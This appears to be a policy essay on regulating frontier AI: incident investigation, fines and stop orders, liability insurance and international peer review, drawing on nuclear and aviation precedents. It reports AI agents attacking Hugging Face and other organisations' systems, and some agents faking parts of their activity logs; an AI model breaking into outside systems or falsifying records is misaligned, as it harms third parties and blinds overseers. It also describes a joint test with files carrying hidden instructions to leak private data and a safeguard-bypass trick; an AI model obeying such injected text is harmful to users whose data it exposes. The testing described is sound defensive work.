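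OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their report disclosed much about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of the security failures, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed them. Kemeny's commission had much more freedom. Congress gave it the power to compel testimony, and it could criticise both the plant's owner and the NRC.

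A permanent body for investigating AI incidents could work like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aircraft accidents. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, to which the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days. It does not write rules or fine anyone. Because it is separate from the aviation regulator, it can report when the regulator contributed to an accident. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to its investigations, but they do not decide what it may examine.

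An investigator of AI incidents would have one big advantage over the NTSB, because it could run the same model again under the same conditions and see how often the failure recurs. To make this possible, the law would have to require companies to preserve the model and the records of what it did. The records also need protection from the agents, since METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Investigating quickly would be harder. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, and by then a developer would have replaced the model. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can make urgent recommendations at any time.

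The United States has already tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, had no power to compel evidence, but it still published a report in 2024 that severely criticized Microsoft's security. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. An AI board would need powers and a budget set by statute to avoid having its work cut short in the same way.

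### Does punishment discourage reporting?

A company that reports an incident may face investigations and lawsuits as a result. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, California's attorney general opened an investigation and a campaign group sued. A developer that had kept a similar incident secret would have faced none of this. Arnold and Llerena likewise point out that voluntary disclosure in general exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. A compulsory duty to report reduces that disadvantage, provided that companies face worse consequences for hiding an incident than for reporting it.

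Aviation encourages reports without excusing every violation. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, and it removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

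AI regulators could copy some of this. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, but there are so few frontier developers that outsiders might still guess which company a report came from. A safer policy would be for the regulator to promise not to use a prompt and complete report as evidence for a penalty, but to remain free to act on what it finds independently. The protection should be stronger for individual engineers than for their employers. An engineer who admits leaving a test computer connected to the internet provides useful information, and firing that engineer would discourage the rest of the team from reporting mistakes. A company that knew about the connection for a month and kept testing has a much weaker claim to leniency.

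## Fines, orders to stop and liability

Violations of safety rules range from filing a report a day late to losing control of a dangerous system, so a regulator needs more than one way to respond. Nuclear regulators have several, up to an order to shut down. The EU gained similar powers over AI models in August 2026 but had not used the strongest of them by December.

### From a warning to a shutdown

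In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases end, the regulator persuades and warns. If that fails, it orders the company to fix the problem, then fines it, and finally suspends or revokes its licence. Companies cooperate with the mild measures partly because they know severe ones can follow. A regulator that can only close a company has trouble deterring small breaches, because nobody believes it would close a company over one.

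NRC inspectors usually just record a minor violation and check that the operator corrects it. For a more serious one, the NRC issues a notice of violation, and the operator has to explain the cause and the remedy in writing. The NRC can add a fine, now more than $300,000 per violation per day, or order changes to the licence. It can also skip the early steps and order an immediate shutdown if safety requires it.

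According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A week later the Commission (NRC) ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down one reactor within 36 hours and keep the other, which was being refuelled, out of service. The reason it gave was that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The NRC did not have to prove that an accident was likely.

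Milder measures had already failed. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1989 review by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had issued eight notices of violation against the plant since 1970 and that the owner had paid $485,000 in penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC also imposed a $1.25 million fine after the shutdown, its largest up to then. The closure cost far more, since a reactor of that size produces about 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, worth $720,000 at an assumed 3 cents each. The fine therefore equalled less than two days' output from one reactor.

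The order lasted two years. The company had to identify the causes and submit a plan for restarting, and in April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant reopen (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). GAO thought the NRC had handled the restart reasonably but criticised it for having no general criteria for what should happen after a shutdown. Without such criteria, a company cannot be sure what it must do to have the order lifted, and the public cannot tell whether the regulator lifted it too soon.

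A regulator with this much discretion can also be inconsistent. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC was much more lenient when staff slept at Peach Bottom in 2007. The difference was partly because those staff were security guards rather than reactor operators, but the NRC should have explained it better.

### The sanctions in AI law

| Law | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
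|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Starts in January 2027 |
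| Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | Proposal in Congress |

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum fine applies to a company that gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

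Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also order the company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may start with a structured dialogue, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, it can make that promise binding.

The EU cannot fine model providers by the day, although it can fine providers of some applications built on models this way. Article 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act in 2026, allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Extending these penalties to models would be sensible, because a daily penalty gives a company a reason to end a breach quickly.

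The American state laws are much weaker. Under SB 53, California can collect a penalty only if its attorney general sues (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill (California State Assembly analysis). In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins), and members of the public cannot sue under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

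Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Schatz-Warner bill in Congress had no committee vote scheduled in October. Another bill in the U.S. Senate would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that deploy an advanced system without giving the government the required information.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

Neither the European Commission nor California had announced a fine on a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed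 since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to be ready to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission has to establish the facts and hear the company before imposing a fine, so four months without one is not a sign of weakness.

In mid-November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In its complaint, the state alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

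The state sued under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. It is seeking civil penalties and a court order to remove the danger. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if a judge counts each misled customer as a separate violation. These laws may cover an incident that fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, but they are as vague as other broad duties.

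### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from a breach than it gains. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. If *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is the company's gain, the fine deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €50 million by skipping some safety tests and launching a month early. The EU's maximum fine would be 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million. The table compares that fine with a $1 million state fine and the proposed federal penalty of $250,000 a day over 100 days.

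| Chance of detection | $1 million fine | $250,000 a day for 100 days | 3% of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $1.25 million | €30 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $5 million | €120 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $12.5 million | €300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $25 million | €600 million |

At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected EU fine is more than twice the gain, while the expected state fine is $200,000. The state fine would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU fine stops deterring when the chance of detection falls below about 8 per cent (the €50 million gain divided by the €600 million fine). Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself, so audits and whistleblower protection strengthen every penalty in the table.

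Regulators rarely impose these maximum penalties for a first offence. The EU fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code of Practice. But a company that breaks the rules can also lose customers, staff and government contracts, and it could be fined more than once if it violates state law several times. A small penalty may therefore be enough for a company that values its reputation, but it will have little effect on the least careful company.

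The EU's maximum fine can take a larger share of turnover from a small company than from a large one. If turnover is below €500 million, the fixed €15 million figure is higher than the percentage-based one, so a start-up earning €100 million could owe 15 per cent of its turnover. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would instead have linked penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at up to 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, as FPF notes. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that means up to $50 million, then $150 million. Computing cost suits frontier AI better than turnover does, because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

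### An American order to stop

A fine can come too late, so regulators also need to be able to stop an activity. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a law meant for other purposes to order Anthropic to suspend access to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

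The government was worried about a way to get past the models' safeguards against misuse. Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the problem, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other companies' models had it too. Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations on 26 June, and withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

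The order took effect within hours because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that customers could still switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the procedure was poor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The act also exempts such decisions from the ordinary law on court review of government agencies, so a company has few ways to challenge them.

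The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. Outsiders could not check this because the government had published no reasons. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

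### Designing a power to stop

The Commons committee listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among the gaps in Britain's regulation. A law that creates this power has to specify what evidence is enough to use it, who decides and how the company can appeal.

Requiring proof of harm before a regulator can order a stop would defeat the order's purpose, which is to prevent harm. The NRC's "reasonable assurance" standard would work better, but an AI law should add examples, because people disagree more about what makes an AI model unsafe than about what makes a reactor unsafe. Good grounds for a stop would include an agent running out of control on outsiders' computers, the theft of a model's weights, a test showing a dangerous ability that the safeguards do not contain, or a refusal to let the regulator inspect. A successful trick for getting past a model's safeguards should not be enough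 by itself, because testers can find one for almost any model. The regulator should ask how much dangerous help the trick unlocks and whether people can already get that help elsewhere.

The regulation that the European Commission adopted in July allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. The power is useful, but its legal basis is uncertain because it appears in the Commission's own procedural rules, while Article 101 of the Act mentions only fines. A company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted.

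Victor Stello, a senior NRC official, signed the Peach Bottom order, whereas a cabinet secretary was reportedly responsible for the order against Anthropic. People have less reason to suspect political motives when an order comes from an independent regulator. An AI law could let the head of the regulator act alone to stop a model for two weeks, after which a board would have to confirm the order and publish its reasons.

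American reactor owners can demand a hearing after an order, and can challenge its immediate effect if it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", but they have to obey it in the meantime. An AI developer needs the same right but a much faster hearing, because a two-year closure like the Peach Bottom reactors' would outlast the useful life of most models. An order to stop should also state what the developer has to fix before resuming.

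The regulator can sometimes restrict a model instead of switching it off. It could cut the model's access to the internet, limit it to vetted customers, or order the company to go back to an earlier version. Partial measures are easier to justify on early evidence, and they matter more as hospitals and other essential services come to depend on AI.

### Why a recall fails for downloaded weights

A recall works if the people who have the product cooperate. American drivers bring in only about 70 per cent of recalled cars for repair, even though the repair is free and protects them. Someone who downloaded an AI model to commit crimes has a strong reason to keep it. If 100,000 people have a copy and 99 per cent delete it, 1,000 copies remain, and anyone who kept one can share it again.

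An order can still have some effect after an open model is released. The regulator can make websites stop offering the file and forbid businesses to use it, which would slow its spread and leave ordinary users with a safer version. It can also warn hospitals and power companies about the attacks the model makes easier. But none of these steps undoes the release, so for open models the fine and the threat of lawsuits have to influence the developer beforehand.

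### Liability and the limits of bankruptcy

Liability is another way to enforce safety, and it can work even when a regulator hasn't noticed a problem. A developer that has to compensate the people it harms has a reason to prevent even dangers that no rule mentions. Under the usual standard, negligence, victims have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the developer holds the evidence. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that its activity caused the harm.

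Neither standard works well when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €500 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing €100 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of €250 million of damage a year, so society should want it. But the owners can lose no more than €50 billion, so the safeguard saves them only €25 million a year on average, and they have a financial reason to do without it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

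Compulsory insurance reduces this problem. If the company had to carry €300 billion of cover and the insurer priced it accurately, the safeguard would cut the premium by about €150 million a year and pay for itself. But few private insurers would offer that much cover for a single risk, and the nuclear industry had a similar difficulty in the 1950s.

### The Price-Anderson system

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because power companies and their suppliers would not build reactors while one accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage per plant, so the government agreed to provide up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at $560 million. Industry money has since replaced the government's share, and compensation now comes in layers.

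1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all American reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With more than 90 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion.
3. Above that, the companies owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed, but not to pay any particular amount.

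The operator's insurance also covers other companies that a court might hold liable, such as the reactor's designer, so victims do not have to work out whose mistake caused the accident. In an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up most of their legal defences, so their liability is close to strict. The definition is narrow, and the NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not meet it. Insurers nevertheless paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after that accident, beginning with living expenses for families who had left their homes.

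The shared second layer helped INPO's peer pressure to work. No American accident has drawn on it, so nobody knows how well it would perform.

### An AI version, and who pays above the cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024), which Hatz includes in her survey, argues for a similar system for frontier AI. It would cover "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability for these events would be strict (victims would not have to prove carelessness), exclusive (they could claim only against the developer) and limited (the total would be capped). Developers would have to carry insurance.

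Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators, because they lose money when a client has an accident. They could study how disasters might happen, inspect developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules. Insurance would also counter a form of the winner's curse. When several companies estimate the danger of a new model, the one that underestimates it most is likely to release first, and an insurer's price would force that company to consider a second estimate of the danger. Trout presents insurance as a supplement to regulation.

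Exclusive liability is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power, because a hospital or bank that builds on a model would have less reason to be careful if the developer always paid. Restricting the scheme to catastrophes limits this problem. A shared fund would also be less stable than the nuclear one, because it would have perhaps six large contributors instead of dozens. One new way to defeat safeguards could also affect all of them at once.

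Critics of Price-Anderson object that a cap subsidises risk, since the public bears any damage above it. In the earlier example, a cap of €20 billion would reduce the safeguard's value to the owners from €25 million a year to €10 million. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the nuclear subsidy at about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The estimates differ so much because both depend on the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened.

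Removing the cap would not ensure that an operator could pay for a major accident. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but compensation for Fukushima has passed 10 trillion yen, and TEPCO could pay it only with government support. That sum is several times the American fund, which suggests that the cap is too low. TEPCO's need for support also suggests that the state would have to cover the worst losses even if liability were unlimited.

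A cap on liability would probably do more harm in AI than it has in nuclear power. A reactor owner that causes a meltdown loses a plant worth billions of dollars whatever the courts decide, so it has a strong reason to be careful even with a cap. A developer whose model helps a stranger release a pathogen still has its computers and its model. If legislators do offer a cap, they should set it high, deny it to reckless companies and charge for the public's share of the risk. In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes such a charge, with the state as insurer of last resort and each developer's fee based on a survey of experts. The experts' estimates would be rough, but the fee would still give developers more reason to reduce the risk than free protection does.

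## International standards and peer review

A government can fine or stop only the companies within its jurisdiction, but fallout from a reactor can cross borders, and so can an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. Countries with nuclear power have faced this problem for decades without giving any international body the power to close an unsafe reactor.

### The IAEA's two jobs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is best known for its safeguards inspectors, who check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most countries have signed agreements that require them to declare their material and let inspectors count, seal and film it. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

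The IAEA has much less power over safety than over nuclear material, where an inspector who finds plutonium missing may have uncovered a breach of a treaty. The IAEA calls nuclear safety "a national responsibility". Its safety standards are non-binding, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2014). It also sends experts to review a country's arrangements if the government asks, but an expert who finds a weak sea wall can only recommend a stronger one.

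### Pressure without legal force

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examines national regulators through its main safety review, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The country's government first assesses itself against IAEA standards. According to the British regulator ONR, a team of IAEA staff and experts from other countries then studies the country's laws and how its regulator works in practice, and makes recommendations. The government may ask the team to exclude a facility or an agency, but the IAEA expects it to justify the request.

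The IAEA has carried out more than 100 of these peer review missions. In October 2025 a team spent ten days in Kenya, which has no nuclear installations but is considering nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Kenya shows strong commitment to nuclear and radiation safety*. A review is especially useful at that stage because the country can still change its laws before anyone builds a plant. Reviews also help regulators argue for resources, since an official who wants more inspectors can show the finance ministry that foreign experts want them too.

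Visiting experts can be too polite or too easily satisfied. In 2007 an IAEA mission to Japan concluded that NISA, the regulator inside the industry ministry, was effectively independent, and suggested only that the law should make this clearer. Five years later, the parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima found that it was not independent. The IAEA also had trouble learning whether its advice worked. Its officials told GAO that they did not systematically track whether countries followed it.

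Power companies have their own worldwide body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which does much the same work as INPO does in the United States. It began in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, and 144 companies had signed its charter by the time of GAO's review. Since Fukushima, WANO has aimed to review plants every four years, with a follow-up visit halfway through. It also reviews each company's head office every six years, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

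After a plant review, WANO sends the company's chief executive a confidential score. In an interview with EPRI Journal, WANO's head expressed hope that chief executives would discuss their scores with each other. The NRC backed up INPO's peer pressure, but many WANO members operate under weaker regulators, so a company that ignores its confidential score may face no consequences.

### What changed after Chernobyl and Fukushima

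The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By the end of September, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on giving early warning of accidents that could affect other countries and one on helping each other in an emergency. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. None of these treaties created an international inspector with power over reactor safety.

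After Fukushima, the biggest changes were again national. All 16 countries GAO examined had taken steps to improve safety. Several began planning for accidents at more than one reactor on a site, and many regulators concentrated on backup power. Internationally, governments asked for more peer review under the existing treaties. Stephen Burns, a former general counsel of the NRC who had spent his career in the system, called this modest but pragmatic in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2012). He thought the accident had exposed a lack of vigilance in applying the accepted principles, not a gap in the principles themselves.

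In 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination of the land around them, and that older plants be upgraded towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 the parties settled for the Vienna Declaration, which has similar aims but is not binding. The EU, a smaller group of countries, had already put such a goal into a binding directive in 2014.

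Burns also describes a trade-off between specific rules and wide participation that matters for any AI treaty. Nearly every country with a nuclear power plant has joined the safety conventions, which set out regulators' and operators' duties only in general terms. The conventions on nuclear liability are much more specific, and the main difficulty has been getting countries to join them.

### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

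Seokki Cha's *Towards an International Regulatory Framework for AI Safety* (2024) takes the IAEA's safety work as its model. Cha wants countries to agree on common safety norms for AI, so that national rules differ less, and to keep updating those norms as the risks change. Hatz lists Cha among the scholars who see useful functions in the IAEA but also stress the limits of the comparison.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives a more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His proposed International AI Agency would write standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries benefit from AI. It would grow in stages. National institutes would first test models together, and governments would then agree on safeguards at summits. Later the agency would monitor compliance remotely and try out inspections of data centres. Only countries whose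 rules it had certified could import the most advanced chips.

Belfield answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree on how dangerous AI is. He replies that joint testing would produce the evidence they need. The second is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or seal. Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are easy to find, though he acknowledges that this holds only while the most dangerous models need so much computing power. The third is that the IAEA itself is a failure. He replies that most assessments find it has been remarkably successful.

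The plan also conflates the IAEA's two jobs. The agency's compulsory inspections check whether nuclear material has been diverted, while its safety reviews are voluntary. Belfield, however, compares shared methods for testing AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", and writes that the agency monitors power plants to ensure they comply with safety rules. An agency that could enter data centres to enforce safety standards would have a power governments have never given the IAEA.

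Reviewing regulators would be more realistic. A visiting team could ask whether an AI regulator has enough evaluators, can get access to models and can punish a company without a minister's approval. The team would not need to see any model's weights, so companies and intelligence agencies would have less reason to object. The EU's AI Office, for example, had few evaluators, which such a team would quickly have noticed.

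Aviation shows how reviews of this kind can have some force. The American aviation authority checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until Mexico regained the higher rating more than two years later. The downgrade mattered because Mexico's airlines could not do without access to the American market. Belfield's chip rule would work similarly, although a country that expected to fail the review would have a strong reason to make its own chips.

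### The network of AI institutes

A network of government institutes set up in November 2024 is the closest thing to an international body for AI safety testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", and the network now concentrates on how to measure what AI systems can do.

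According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and estimate the uncertainty in the result. They had not settled how much to publish when a detailed report could help somebody misuse a model.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, so the United States, which drafted first, has shaped the common text. NIST (2026) stated that the American testing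 centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good science. The members will work on AI agents next.

The network cannot require companies or governments to do anything, and its coordinator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), does not want that role. In October 2026, AISI offered to help the industry develop good practices that might later become formal standards, but it did not seek to make them compulsory (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

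### What the joint tests found

In a joint pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how differences in method affected the results. A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

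The third exercise, which every member except the United States joined, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the part that covered fraud and leaks of private information. The testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.

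The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, the best results reached about 99 per cent. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. Each model was tested only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

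The exercise was more informative about testing than about the two models. Two other AI models graded the agents' work, and human graders disagreed with them on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient. A regulator that relied on one of them would therefore get a different answer from a human's in at least about one case in seven.

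The humans did not always agree either, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. The answer depends on what a society considers private, so better measurement will not settle it. Countries would have to agree on many such cases before one could rely on another's pass mark.

Relying on another country's tests in this way is called mutual recognition. Aviation regulators do it for aircraft, although trust can break down. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, European officials carried out their own review instead of relying on the American one. In AI, Singapore and the United States took a small step toward mutual recognition in 2023 by publishing a table that shows companies where Singapore's testing framework overlaps with NIST's. The table saves some paperwork, but neither it nor the network's guidance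 makes one country's test count as legal approval in another.

### A global convention and China's position

Other British politicians besides Burnham want an international agreement. The House of Commons committee that counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements has called for evidence on a global AI safety convention. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each country decide how to apply those principles to private companies.

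Early warning seems a good place to start, judging by the nuclear record. A treaty could require each government to warn another country as soon as it learns that an AI system developed on its own territory has entered computers in that country. Governments agreed to the nuclear equivalent within months of the Chernobyl accident, partly because it required little of them and any of them might need the warning. An AI treaty would work only if national law made companies report such events to their own governments first, which most AI laws do not yet do.

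China does not belong to the network of institutes, but it supports common standards. In 2023 its government proposed principles for governing AI worldwide and objected to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries. In July 2025 it called for faster work on safety standards through the main international standards bodies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. China would probably regard Belfield's chip rule as creating the kind of exclusive group it opposes, particularly since American export controls already restrict its access to advanced chips.

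*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write standards together.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and like-minded countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
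| All countries, as in the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining models |

This division of labour makes sense because the United States and China can agree on whom to call when an AI agent escapes even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable or what a chatbot may say about politics. But thresholds written without China would not bind one of the two countries that build most of the advanced models.

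### Why national rules converge or drift apart

A large market's rules can spread beyond its borders. Companies often find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, while complaining that other parts of the EU's rules would harm innovation. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests that model for biological risks to meet EU rules, people outside Europe benefit too.

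The effect is weaker for rules about release, since a company can withhold a model from one market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. European rules therefore influence what companies do to a model before release more than where they release it.

Fear of falling behind other countries pushes governments to regulate less. According to CSIS, the Trump administration turned American policy towards deregulation to win the AI race, particularly against China. The administration's July 2025 action plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of software flaws, a senior White House adviser said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released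 "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June made testing voluntary.

The American state bills and the EU's rules impose similar duties but cover different dangers. CSIS notes that the state bills define a catastrophe by high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Two companies could therefore publish frameworks with identical headings while preparing for different events.

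An AI company can move its research to a country with laxer rules and still serve the same customers. Governments that fear this need to know whether their rivals enforce the rules they announce. Peer review could give them some evidence, but it would do little to ease the race between the United States and China unless both countries let outsiders examine their regulators.
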